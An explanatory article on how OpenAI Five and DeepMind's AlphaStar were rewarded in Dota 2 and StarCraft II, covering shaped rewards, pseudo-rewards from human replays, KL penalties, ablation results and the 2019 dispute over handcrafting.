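OpenAI Five then killed three of OG's heroes in quick succession, gathered in the middle lane and attacked the base. Within about two minutes it had destroyed two towers and both barracks there. At that point in the game, these buildings were worth about 7 points to each hero, more than the 5 points for winning. The reward strongly encouraged the attack, but a good human team would also destroy buildings while the defenders are dead, so we can't separate the reward's influence from good judgement here.

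Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* argued that OpenAI Five still preferred short-term strategies and won mainly because its early gambles succeeded. This explanation fits the 21-minute second game better than the first, in which OG were slightly ahead almost halfway through.

OpenAI then let the public look for weaknesses for four days. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games, to 29 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it won 99% of the rest. If the shaped reward left OpenAI Five with habits that human players could easily exploit, very few of these teams found them.

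## How AlphaStar was rewarded for following human strategies

OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 heroes for events that usually help any team, such as gaining gold. Such rewards are harder to choose in StarCraft II because the value of a building depends heavily on the player's plan. For example, a Stargate, which produces Protoss air units, is essential for an air attack but a waste of minerals for a player about to attack on the ground.

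DeepMind rewarded every AlphaStar agent for winning, but gave no general reward for collecting minerals or destroying enemies. It also rewarded some agents for playing in a particular way. In the version that beat two professional players in December 2018, this could mean building a certain unit. In the final version, from October 2019, it meant following a strategy from a human game.

### Agents with different objectives

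The first version of AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. It learned to imitate human games and then trained for 14 days in a league, a growing population of current and past agents that play one another. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of this version, explains that each agent had its own objective, which kept the league diverse. Diversity matters because an agent that meets only one strategy may never learn to handle the others.

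Part of an agent's objective was to beat certain opponents, either one particular rival or a broad range of them. Some agents also had a preference for a way of playing, such as building more of a certain unit. Yekun (2019), in *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II*, calls this preference an intrinsic reward.

Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said in January 2019 that most agents received a reward only for the result of a game, but that one received 1 for a win, or 2 if it had also built at least one disruptor, a Protoss unit that fires a slow, explosive ball.

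That is a large bonus. If a loss counted as −1, the agent would earn the same average reward, 0.2, by winning 60% of its games without disruptors or 40% with them, so it would accept many more losses to use disruptors. But it had to win to collect the bonus, so it gained nothing by building a disruptor and neglecting the rest of the game. An agent like this can be a useful opponent even if it is not especially strong, because the other agents have to learn to deal with disruptors.

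DeepMind adapted the objectives during training to make the league more difficult while keeping it diverse. It did not explain whether researchers or a program chose each objective. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) lists population-based training among the methods DeepMind had made public. In this method, a program copies the settings of successful agents and varies them slightly, so DeepMind may have automated some of the changes to the objectives.

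DeepMind had used evolution to set rewards for agents playing Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. In the main paper on AlphaStar, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write that those agents reached human level with pseudo-rewards that evolved during training, which addressed a hard credit assignment problem. In such a scheme, each agent has its own weights for intermediate events, and the weights of agents that win more often spread through the population. People still choose which events can earn a reward, but they don't have to guess how much each one is worth, whereas OpenAI's team did.

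### The objectives in the final league

DeepMind (2019) announced the final version of AlphaStar on 30 October. It played all three races and had to view the map through a camera, as human players do. DeepMind trained it for 44 days in a league with twelve learning agents and saved copies of them during training, which produced almost 900 distinct players.

The twelve agents had three roles. DeepMind's goal was to make the three main agents strong, one for each race. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

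DeepMind no longer needed a different reward for each role. It had replaced the January objective of beating a particular rival with a rule for choosing opponents. A main exploiter received the usual reward for winning, but it played only against the main agents and their earlier versions, so it had to learn to beat them to earn that reward. A league exploiter earned the same reward by beating past players from the whole league. For the main agents, the rule favoured the past players that beat them most often. In about half of a main agent's games, a past player that beat it 50% of the time was roughly five times as likely to be its opponent as one that beat it 10% of the time.

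DeepMind also dropped the preferences for particular units and replaced them with pseudo-rewards for following a strategy from a human replay. Vinyals and colleagues describe these as part of the main agents' training, but they also write that the three roles differ only in their opponents, in when the program saves a copy of the agent, and in how often an agent starts again. It is therefore not entirely clear whether the exploiters received pseudo-rewards as well.

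### A reward for winning, without a discount

AlphaStar received a reward at the end of each game of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as in DeepMind's 2017 experiments. Vinyals and colleagues did not discount this reward, so that it would accurately reflect the goal of winning. A win in the thirtieth minute was worth as much as a win in the fifth, so AlphaStar had no incentive to hurry or delay. Even with its longest horizon, OpenAI Five discounted a win ten minutes away to about half its value.

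Without a discount, credit assignment is harder because any of the thousands of actions in a typical game of about ten minutes could be responsible for the result. DeepMind relied on the value function to narrow down which actions mattered. During training, it gave the value function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's. If the opponent was secretly preparing an attack, the value function could predict trouble before the agent saw it, so the agent's earlier actions were not penalized for what looked like a sudden reversal.

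Yekun reports that the value function also received many of the game's score metrics, including the resources collected, the value of the units destroyed and the time that production buildings had been idle. DeepMind's first StarCraft II agents had learned to hoard minerals when rewarded for changes in the Blizzard score. This kind of information is much safer as an input to the value function, because the agent gets no reward for raising a score, and the value function can learn to ignore the score if it does not lead to wins.

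DeepMind also added the upgoing policy update, which helps an agent learn from games it played well for a while and then lost. Suppose the value function estimates a position at 0, the agent makes a good attack that raises the estimate to 0.4, and then it blunders and loses. If only the final result counted, the attack would receive a return of −1. The upgoing update cuts off the return at the blunder and uses the estimate of 0.4 instead, so training makes the attack more likely.

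### Strategies that an agent won't find by accident

Even with good credit assignment, an agent can learn only from things it has tried, and a sparse reward discourages it from trying new strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. When it first builds air units, it uses them clumsily and does worse than before. Training then makes it less likely to build air units again, although they might have been better with practice.

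David Choi, one of the paper's lead authors, describes a longer example in a master's thesis (Choi (2020), in *AlphaStar*). Banshees are Terran air units that can turn invisible and harass an unprepared opponent. To use them well, a player has to scout the opponent, construct the required buildings in sequence, produce the Banshee, research its cloak, and then attack, hide and retreat at the right moments. Choi argues that leaving out any one of these steps is worse than not trying the strategy at all.

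Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an exploring agent got each of the five steps right by chance in 1% of games. If the steps were independent, it would complete the plan in one game out of ten billion. An agent that had learned from people and got each step right half the time would complete the plan in about 3% of games, often enough to learn from the results.

DeepMind could have rewarded the agent for each step with shaped rewards like OpenAI's, but the designers would have needed a separate list of rewards for every strategy, so they took the lists from human games instead.

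### Turning a replay into a strategy

Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 replays from players in roughly the top 22%. For each player in each replay, they extracted a statistic called z, which summarises the player's strategy in two parts. The build order is the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in sequence. The cumulative statistics record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any point in the game.

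For example, the z of a Protoss player might contain an opening that leads quickly to a Stargate. It might also record that the player later used Oracles, a type of air unit, but never researched Blink, an upgrade that lets ground units called Stalkers teleport short distances. It would not include how the player moved these units in a fight or decided when to retreat, so the agent would have to learn those skills elsewhere.

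AlphaStar's network receives z as an input alongside what it observes in the game. During imitation learning, it was given the z from a human player's game and had to predict each of that player's actions. This z listed buildings that the player had not yet made. If z included a Stargate, the network could learn that the player would soon build one, and how players usually prepared for it. By the time reinforcement learning began, the network already had some ability to follow a strategy that DeepMind gave it.

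During imitation learning, DeepMind replaced z with zeros 10% of the time. The network then had to predict the player's actions from the observations alone, so it also learned to play without a given strategy.

In some games during reinforcement learning, the program sampled a z at random from the human data and rewarded the agent for following it. In other games, the agent received no z and chose its own strategy. Sampling gave the agent experience with many openings, including ones it would have abandoned if it had always picked the strategy most likely to win at the time.

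Vinyals and colleagues write that other researchers could use a statistic like z in other domains, but that choosing what to put in it took knowledge of StarCraft. The designers had to know that openings and unit types summarize a strategy well. But they didn't have to decide which openings or units were good, whereas OpenAI's team had to set a reward for each kind of event in Dota 2.

They also used z to make opponents outside the league for testing AlphaStar. They picked 17 interesting strategies by hand, such as an early attack with defensive cannons or an early move into flying units, and trained agents with z fixed to each.

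### Measuring how well an agent follows the build order

To reward an agent for following a human build order, Vinyals and colleagues measured how far the agent's own build order was from the human one. They used edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another.

Take a Protoss opening shortened to five buildings, leaving out workers:

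Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Nexus, Cybernetics Core

The Pylon powers other buildings, the Gateway produces soldiers, and the Assimilator collects gas. The Nexus is a second base, and the Cybernetics Core unlocks more advanced units.

Suppose the agent builds an extra Gateway and then continues with the plan:

Pylon, Gateway, Gateway, Assimilator, Nexus

Comparing the two lists position by position would count three differences, because the extra Gateway pushes everything after it back one place. The edit distance is 2, because deleting the second Gateway and adding a Cybernetics Core at the end gives the human list. Edit distance therefore penalizes an agent less for inserting one building and then returning to the plan.

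A simple way to turn this distance into a reward is to give the agent a positive reward whenever the distance falls and a negative one whenever it rises. The table shows this for the agent with the extra Gateway, using rewards of 1 and −1.

| Building the agent adds | Edit distance afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | |
| Pylon | 4 | +1 |
| Gateway | 3 | +1 |
| Second Gateway | 3 | 0 |
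| Assimilator | 3 | 0 |
| Nexus | 2 | +1 |

The agent earns 3 in total, compared with 5 for following the plan exactly. It earns nothing for the Assimilator because its build order still needs three changes to match the plan: deleting the second Gateway and adding the last two buildings.

The measure also depends on the order of the buildings. If the agent skips the Assimilator and builds it last, it earns 1 for each of its first four buildings and then loses 1 for the Assimilator, again ending with a total of 3. It loses 1 because the late Assimilator has to be deleted to match the list, and an Assimilator still has to be inserted in the right place.

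### Measuring the rest of the strategy

DeepMind compared the cumulative statistics using Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ. Yekun includes a few lines of code that compute it.

The statistics work like a long checklist of everything that can appear in a game. This table shows six of its entries for a human Protoss player and an agent.

| Entry | Human game | Agent so far | Different? |
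|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stalker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stargate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oracle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dark Templar | No | No | No |
| Blink | No | Yes | Yes |

The Hamming distance is 3. If the agent now builds a Stargate, the distance falls to 2, and if it then produces an Oracle, the distance falls to 1. With a reward of 1 for each reduction, the agent would earn 2 in total. It can't remove the last difference because it has already researched Blink.

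A checklist like this does not account for timing or quantity. The agent gets the same credit for building an Oracle in the sixth minute as in the twentieth, and no extra credit for a second one. It could therefore collect the reward by building one Oracle and leaving it at home. But an idle Oracle wastes resources and makes a win slightly less likely, so the reward for winning discourages this. If the agent does attack with the Oracle, it gets practice with air units that it would otherwise have avoided.

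### Why this reward changes the best policy

Rewarding changes in distance resembles potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to minus the distance. Without discounting, these rewards add up over a game to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever happens in between. In the build order example, the total is 5 − 2 = 3.

However, the potential at the end of the game is −2 rather than zero, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. An agent that follows z closely gets more reward than one that ignores it, even if they win equally often. DeepMind wanted this effect, because a reward that left the best policy unchanged could have helped the agent learn faster but would not have given it a lasting reason to keep playing strategies that won less often.

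Vinyals and colleagues write only that the pseudo-rewards measure these distances, and refer to a supplementary file for the details. The timing of the rewards does not affect which build order receives the most in total. If the program subtracted the final distance only once, at the end, the agent with the extra Gateway would receive −2 and an agent that followed the plan exactly would receive 0, so the gap would still be 2. But rewarding the agent after each building makes learning easier, because the penalty comes immediately after the building that was a mistake.

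### When the pseudo-rewards apply

Each type of pseudo-reward was active 25% of the time. If there was one for the build order and one for the cumulative statistics, and the program switched them on independently, then neither was active about 56% of the time and both were active about 6% of the time.

Vinyals and colleagues do not explain why they chose 25%, but an agent that always received the reward might follow its z even when that meant certain defeat, for example by finishing a second base while an enemy army was attacking the first. Because the pseudo-rewards were usually off, the agent could practise human strategies and also learn when to abandon them.

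How closely an agent follows z also depends on the size of the pseudo-reward. The paper describes the overall loss, the quantity that training reduces, as a weighted sum, but leaves the settings to the supplementary files. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so raising the chance of winning by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the average reward. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each step of edit distance were worth 0.01. Matching all 20 items in a build order would then earn 0.2, as much as ten percentage points of win rate. If each step were worth 0.1, a full match would earn 2, and the agent would do as well by following z and losing as by ignoring it and winning.

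These figures apply while the pseudo-reward is active. If the agent has no information about whether the pseudo-reward is active, the average incentive is a quarter as large.

### Keeping the rewards apart

AlphaStar had a separate value function for each reward. One predicted the result of the game, and others predicted how much pseudo-reward the agent would still earn for following z. OpenAI Five instead added all its rewards together and learned one value function for the total.

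Suppose an agent's z includes an early Nexus, but the agent sees an attack coming and builds a defensive structure instead. Its expected result might rise by 0.3 while its expected build order reward falls by 1. With separate value functions, the training program can record both changes and then weigh them. If a step of edit distance has a weight of 0.1, the total change is 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so training makes the defensive structure more likely. If the weight is 0.5, the total change is −0.2, so training makes the structure less likely.

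The pseudo-rewards were active only some of the time, so the same position could lead to quite different total rewards depending on which were on. This variation would have acted as noise and made a single value function harder to train. Using separate value functions for the different rewards keeps that noise out of the estimate of who is winning.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a smaller version of AlphaStar from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, which they describe in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*. Their training program has the same structure and adds up four losses. The first covers the value functions and the ordinary policy updates, including the pseudo-rewards for following z, and the second is the upgoing update. The third penalizes departures from human play, and the fourth encourages the agent to keep some randomness in its choices.

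Liu and colleagues also limit the value function's output to between −1 and 1, the range of the reward for the result. If b is the number that the network produces, the value is

(2/π) × arctan(πb/2)

For b = 1 this gives 0.64, and for b = 5 it gives 0.92. However large b becomes, the program's prediction never exceeds the value of a certain win.

### Starting from human play and staying close to it

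The pseudo-rewards would have been of little use to an agent that began with random actions, because it would rarely have built the first few items on the list, let alone used them to win. Every AlphaStar agent therefore started as a copy of the supervised agent, which was trained only to imitate human replays. DeepMind had refined the supervised agent on 16,000 winning games by very strong players, and on average it was already better than 84% of ranked human players.

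The program reset a main exploiter to the supervised agent each time it added a copy of that exploiter to the league, and it reset a league exploiter 25% of the time. It never reset the main agents, but they kept facing opponents that had recently restarted from an agent trained on human games and then developed in a new direction.

An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it. If ground attacks win more often in the first few days of training, an agent may stop building Stargates and lose its skills with air units. DeepMind therefore added a KL penalty, which penalizes the agent for choosing actions with probabilities that differ from the supervised agent's. The January version had already used the same idea under the name policy distillation.

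The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p(a) is the supervised agent's probability for action a and q(a) is the current agent's, the divergence is

KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

where the sum runs over all possible actions. It is zero when the two agents have the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose that in a certain game situation the supervised agent builds a Stargate 10% of the time and something else 90% of the time. If the current agent builds one only 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14. At 0.1% it rises to 0.37, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The agent can still learn to prefer other buildings, but the penalty for abandoning the Stargate completely is very large.

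This depends on which agent comes first in the formula. If p and q were swapped, the divergence in this example would never exceed about 0.11, however rarely the agent built a Stargate. The swapped version is very large when an agent often does something that people almost never do. Vinyals and colleagues describe the penalty in words as the divergence between the supervised and the current policy, which fits the unswapped version but does not confirm that they used it.

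The KL penalty applies to every decision the agent makes, including how to move units in a fight, regardless of how the game turns out. The pseudo-rewards depend on what the agent has built and don't constrain how the agent uses it. The penalty alone would have encouraged the agent to open with a Stargate about as often as human players do, whereas z can require a Stargate in one game and forbid it in the next.

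The rewards for following z and the KL penalty may also have reinforced each other. The supervised agent can take z as an input too, and it builds a Stargate much more often when its z includes one. If the training program gave the supervised agent and the current agent the same z when it compared them, the KL penalty would also have pulled the current agent towards the sampled strategy. In experiments that removed parts of the system, DeepMind found this use of human data critical to good performance.

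None of these methods was designed to disappear as the agent improved. AlphaStar's KL penalty continued throughout training, and Vinyals and colleagues don't describe it shrinking during each game, as OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers did. An agent that found a strategy no human uses would have had to win enough extra games with it to offset the penalty.

### Playing without a given strategy

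DeepMind tested AlphaStar's unconditional policy against people on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online ladder. The agent received no z, so it had to choose its own strategy in every game. It could still play an opening it had practised for a pseudo-reward, but only because training had made that opening part of its policy.

The value functions were no longer needed either, since they are used only to improve the policy during training. AlphaStar needed 55 million of its 139 million weights to play.

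## What human-derived rewards did to AlphaStar's play

DeepMind tested its use of human data more directly than OpenAI tested its reward weights. Vinyals and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to measure what they contribute, comparing agents that used different amounts of human data. They also looked at how varied the agents' play was. After AlphaStar's public games in 2019, players and researchers studied its style and mistakes.

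### Adding human data step by step

In the ablation, the agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. The league contained main agents but no exploiters. Each agent trained for at most 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the speed of the full league. The final AlphaStar trained for 44 days.

| Agent | Elo | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
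|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | | |
| Imitation only (the supervised agent) | 936 | 787 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent | 1,020 | 84 | 55% |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 | 380 | 72% |
| The same, plus the strategy statistic z | 1,540 | 140 | 59% |

Vinyals and colleagues print the Elo formula with e instead of the usual 10, so a given rating gap implies a smaller advantage than it would in chess. With the usual formula, a 140-point lead would give an expected score of 69% instead of 59%. They estimated each rating from 11,000 games against a fixed group of test agents, so the last column is calculated from the ratings, not from direct matches.

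On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II is rated 418. The agent without human data reached 149. In 2017, DeepMind's first agents also failed to beat the easiest opponent, after about a seventeenth as much training. Better networks and algorithms evidently did not solve the problem by themselves, at least not within 10 billion steps.

Starting from the supervised agent made by far the largest difference. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved, and including the penalty added another 380. This suggests that agents without the penalty soon lost some of the useful habits they had learned from people.

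Another possible explanation is that the penalty made training more stable, which could have helped the agent even if it was in no danger of forgetting human strategies. Liu (2021), who had worked on mini-AlphaStar, notes this stabilizing effect in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, a critical study based partly on 90 replays of AlphaStar's games.

### What the last 140 points measure

Only the last row of the table involves the pseudo-rewards, and it appears to add both z as an input and the reward for following it. The input could help without the reward, especially if the KL penalty already pulled the agent towards the strategy in z. The pseudo-rewards could therefore account for most of the 140 points or almost none of them. They could even have weakened the agent, if the input alone added more than 140.

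The size of each gain also depends on the order of the steps. The KL penalty and z both keep human strategies in use, so whichever comes second adds less. If DeepMind had introduced z before the KL penalty, z might have added more than 140 points and the penalty less than 380.

The step that added z still raised the main agent's rating about as much as adding either kind of exploiter, and DeepMind considered exploiters a central part of its method. In the same simplified setup, adding main exploiters to the league raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1,824.

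The test opponents may have favoured agents trained on human data. They were 40 early Protoss agents from the full league, all of which had started from human play, and 17 agents that followed human strategies hand-picked by DeepMind. Agents that had practised human strategies were probably better prepared for these opponents. DeepMind did want AlphaStar to do well against human strategies, but the ratings are weaker evidence of how the agents would have fared against unfamiliar ones.

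The ablation's short training time makes its result harder to apply to the final AlphaStar. A strategy that needs a lot of practice may not start winning games within two days, so the ablation could underestimate the value of keeping the agent playing it. It could also miss a drawback of human data that appears only later, when the agent has learned most of what it can from people.

### How varied the agents were

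Vinyals and colleagues write that the supervised agents can build every unit in the game and that their play varies noticeably from game to game. They also counted the units that the supervised and final Protoss agents built in self-play, but they don't claim that the final agent can build every unit.

In the full league, the Protoss agents changed the mix of units they built over the 44 days. The exploiters switched between mixes more quickly than the main agents did. This division of labour was sensible because the exploiters could try risky strategies while the main agents learned to beat them. But people on the ladder played only against the main agents.

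These counts are averages, so they can't show how much a single agent varied its play. An agent that builds equal numbers of Stalkers and Void Rays on average may use the same mixed army in every game, or an army of Stalkers in half its games and an army of Void Rays in the other half.

The match results also suggest that the exploiters were more varied. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The difference is partly because there were more exploiters than main agents, but also because newer main agents tended to beat older ones.

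Much of the exploiters' variety may have come from human data, since the exploiters repeatedly restarted from the supervised agent. Vinyals and colleagues did not test how much of that variety depended on the restarts.

### Tests against hand-picked strategies

DeepMind kept the 17 agents with hand-picked strategies, such as the early cannon attack, out of the league and used them to test its main agents as well. As training went on, the main agents beat more of them in over half of 160 games. (The caption of the figure has this the wrong way round, but the axis label and the main text agree that the main agents improved.)

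This shows that the main agents were learning to handle a range of plans, including some they might not have chosen themselves. The opponents were new to them, but the opponents' strategies came from the same kind of human data that supplied the main agents' z, so the main agents may have practised against very similar plans. The result is therefore a good test of whether AlphaStar could still defend against known human strategies, but only weak evidence of how it would respond to a new one.

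AlphaStar had learned to answer the cannon attack by sending workers to destroy the buildings before the cannons were ready, but such a defence can be narrow. In one replay that Liu studied, a human opponent squeezed a cannon into a tight space between two Pylons. AlphaStar's workers split up and failed to destroy the cannon in time, and AlphaStar lost the game.

### Results on the public ladder

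AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league on Battle.net, with all three races. The table gives its ratings on Blizzard's scale, which is similar to Elo.

| Race | Supervised agent | Final agent | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

Reinforcement learning raised AlphaStar's rating by more than 2,000 points for each race, so the human data did not stop it from becoming far stronger than the supervised agent it started from. It ended up close to the level of the players, all rated above 6,200, whose winning games DeepMind had used to refine that agent. The human data may have kept it from going higher, but the similarity could also be a coincidence, since DeepMind also limited how fast AlphaStar could act and ended its training after 44 days.

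AlphaStar played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games do not measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. Most of its opponents had no chance to see the same opening many times and prepare for it.

### The same openings again and again

The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said in a comment DeepMind published with its results that AlphaStar had "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the two professionals who lost to the first version, also thought it had developed its own strategies, but he could still spot weaknesses. Both players had advised DeepMind on the project.

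Liu found AlphaStar's play repetitive. In 28 of its 30 Zerg games, it built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, a type of ground unit. In most of its Protoss games, it harassed the opponent with Adepts and Oracles. Liu was disappointed to find no strategies that were new to human players.

*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a forum post by someone who used to follow StarCraft II closely, gives a similar description. AlphaStar had a few solid openings for each race and controlled its units superbly, but hardly reacted to what its opponents did. Its Zerg attacks came early and were easy to stop if the opponent expected them.

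These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can use the same ordinary opening in every game and still fight, retreat and combine its units in ways that surprise a professional. The human data may explain part of this pattern, since z specifies an opening but not how to fight. But the KL penalty covers every decision, so AlphaStar was also under some pressure to fight like a human.

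The repetition is harder to attribute to the pseudo-rewards. Sampling z from many replays should have taught AlphaStar to play many openings, but it received no z on the ladder. Its ladder games therefore show which openings it preferred but not the full range it could play. With a new z in each game, its play might have looked much more varied.

Liu gives a better explanation for the lack of variety. A main agent learns the best response to a mixture of opponents, and that response can be a single strategy. The reward for winning gives the agent no incentive to vary its play from game to game. Exploiters can eventually learn to beat a predictable agent, but a human player might notice the same habit within a few games.

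### Failing to adapt

Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, one of Britain's top professionals, played against AlphaStar and watched its other matches. When one opponent built an army of only air units, AlphaStar "didn't adapt its play and ended up losing," Sekha said in the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*. Sekha added that weaker players often play in such odd ways.

DeepMind had used air units as its main example of a strategy that human data would preserve, and one of its 17 hand-picked strategies was an early move into flying units. AlphaStar may have been well prepared for the usual version of this strategy but unable to counter an army that good players rarely build. David Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher, also thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game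 StarCraft II*.

Other mistakes do not seem to come from imitating people too closely. In one game that Liu describes, a human Zerg player defended with Lurkers, which are invisible until a detector such as an Observer reveals them. AlphaStar's army retreated and came back several times over a few minutes. It could have built a detector but never did. Human players routinely build detectors against invisible units, so AlphaStar would have done better here by copying them.

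The way DeepMind used z could have contributed to this mistake. Suppose a player in a replay builds an Observer because the opponent has Lurkers. The z from that game includes an Observer, and the network received z from the first minute during imitation learning, so it could predict the Observer without learning to recognise the signs of Lurkers. DeepMind rarely removed z at this stage, but AlphaStar played without it on the ladder. This explanation is a guess, and AlphaStar also played without z in part of its reinforcement learning, which should have corrected some of the problem.

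The pseudo-rewards may also have discouraged scouting. AlphaStar picked its plan, z, before the game, without knowing what the opponent would do. If it then found that the plan was poor, it gave up some reward by changing it. The pseudo-rewards were usually off, which limited this effect, but they did not themselves reward scouting. A later agent, ROA-Star, received a direct reward for it.

The forum post instead attributes this to a lack of causal reasoning. It argues that AlphaStar could not work out how an opponent would respond to a move, so the league had to discover each response by trial and error. In one example, AlphaStar trapped its own Terran units behind its factories. It could have lifted a factory out of the way, but it destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units could leave. A reply disputes the general claim on the grounds that reinforcement learning could in principle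 find the computation needed for causal reasoning, though it might take a long time.

The post also claims that AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss agents were weaker against human Zerg players because training against the league's Zerg agents had not prepared them for long games. The ladder results give this little support. The Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against Zerg, and its rating was slightly higher against Zerg than against Protoss. The Terran agent's rating against Zerg was lower than against Terran but about the same as against Protoss. With so few games, a modest weakness is still possible.

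### Did human data keep AlphaStar from exploiting the interface?

AlphaStar could do some things more easily than people can, such as selecting any group of its own units anywhere on the map, including units outside its camera view. Vinyals and colleagues write that it did not seem to exploit these advantages, and they attribute this to "the human prior", meaning the tendencies it had learned from human play.

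This is plausible, given that AlphaStar started by imitation and was trained with a KL penalty. But the evidence cited is a statement by Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but did not feel superhuman. His statement gives no cause, and DeepMind did not report whether agents trained without human data used these powers more.

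Some people disputed that AlphaStar's control looked human. Scientific American reports that some players identified its accounts partly from actions in the replays that would be extremely difficult for a person. Liu calculated that the Protoss agent made 58% more useful actions per minute than its opponents, excluding camera movements. In one game, Zerglings (small, fast attackers) got in among AlphaStar's workers. A human player would sensibly have retreated, but AlphaStar fought back with the workers, pulled out each injured one, and lost none.

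The limit on AlphaStar's actions also shaped its play. In the simplified setup, removing this limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392, about as much as removing z did. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have perfected its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the human data alone was not enough to keep its strategies varied.

### Useful guidance or a limit on discovery?

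DeepMind used human data to keep AlphaStar practising strategies it would otherwise have abandoned too early. The large gain from the KL penalty and the poor result of the agent trained without human games both suggest that this worked.

Liu argues that the pseudo-rewards and the KL penalty also discourage AlphaStar from exploring new tactics. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, but its search helped it find good moves that people had missed. AlphaStar had no such search, so training it without human data might have left it unable to play.

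Both arguments could be right at different stages of training. An agent needs to learn early on that air units can be useful, but once it plays well, it might benefit from trying an opening that no human uses. The ablation covers only about the first twentieth of the full training time, so it supports DeepMind's argument for the early stage but provides little evidence about expert play.

A better test would continue training four copies of the fully trained league for the same length of time. One copy would keep both the pseudo-rewards and the KL penalty, one would keep only the pseudo-rewards, one would keep only the KL penalty, and one would keep neither. All four would still receive z as an input, so that removing the pseudo-rewards changed only the reward. Researchers could then measure the edit distance between each agent's openings and the closest ones in the 971,000 human replays,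 and test the agents against people and opponents from outside the league.

If the agents without human-derived rewards or penalties won more often with openings unlike any in the replays, the human data had been limiting the search. If they settled on fewer openings and began losing to strategies they could previously beat, the data had been helping agents retain useful knowledge. Training the same four versions from the supervised agent onwards would show whether the answer changes as an agent improves, and how many of the 140 points came from the pseudo-rewards.

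## Late 2019: the dispute over how much human knowledge went in

DeepMind published its main paper on AlphaStar on 30 October 2019, and OpenAI released its paper on OpenAI Five about six weeks later. Each team described the other's system and pointed out where it relied on human knowledge. The exchange was friendly, and Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the AlphaStar project, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's paper. But the two teams counted different things as "handcrafting", and other researchers were already arguing about whether systems like these learn from scratch.

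### What each team wrote about the other

Vinyals and colleagues write that OpenAI trained its heroes with "handcrafted rewards". They add that, unlike DeepMind, OpenAI simplified some of the game's rules, used only some of the heroes, hard-coded parts of the play, and did not restrict its agents to a camera view. Choi gives a similar list in the thesis on AlphaStar and describes it as an agent with "minimal handcrafting".

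Only some of these complaints are about human knowledge. A camera view limits what an agent can see, which matters for a fair match but doesn't tell the agent how to play. Using fewer heroes makes the game easier to learn, although perhaps not by much. In a short test, Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by about 20%. The rewards and the hard-coded decisions, however, contain the designers' ideas about good play.

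Berner and colleagues agree that they hard-coded some decisions, such as which items to buy. They write that AlphaStar handled similar decisions, such as build order, by conditioning on statistics from human replays during training.

This is a fair comparison of how the agents trained, but not of how they played. OpenAI Five followed its item lists in every match, whereas AlphaStar received no z on the public ladder and chose its own build order. But OpenAI also understates how much DeepMind used human games by leaving out the pseudo-rewards and the KL penalty. Vinyals and colleagues compare z to research that learns reward functions from people's preferences.

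### Human input outside the rewards

People contributed much more than rewards to both systems. This table lists the main items.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| What to buy or build | Fixed item list for each hero | Learned, starting from human games |
| Which abilities or upgrades to choose | Fixed order for each hero | Learned, starting from human games |
| Carrying items | Scripts for the courier and each hero's backpack | No equivalent |
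| Games to imitate | None | 971,000 replays, then 16,000 wins by top players |
| Statistics from human games | Which items each hero usually buys | Build orders and cumulative statistics |

OpenAI's scripts drew on expert advice. The team thanks Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for Dota 2 guides and builds. One script copied the human custom of having the poorest heroes on a team buy the wards. It chose the buyers using the network's prediction of how the heroes would rank in wealth at the end of the game.

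OpenAI also wrote filters that hid unusable actions from the network, such as abilities that were still recharging or had no valid target nearby. The network supported up to 30 basic kinds of action, but the filters left an average of 8.1 available in the games against Team OG. Without the filters, the agent would probably have learned to avoid most of the unusable actions, but it would have wasted some early training on them.

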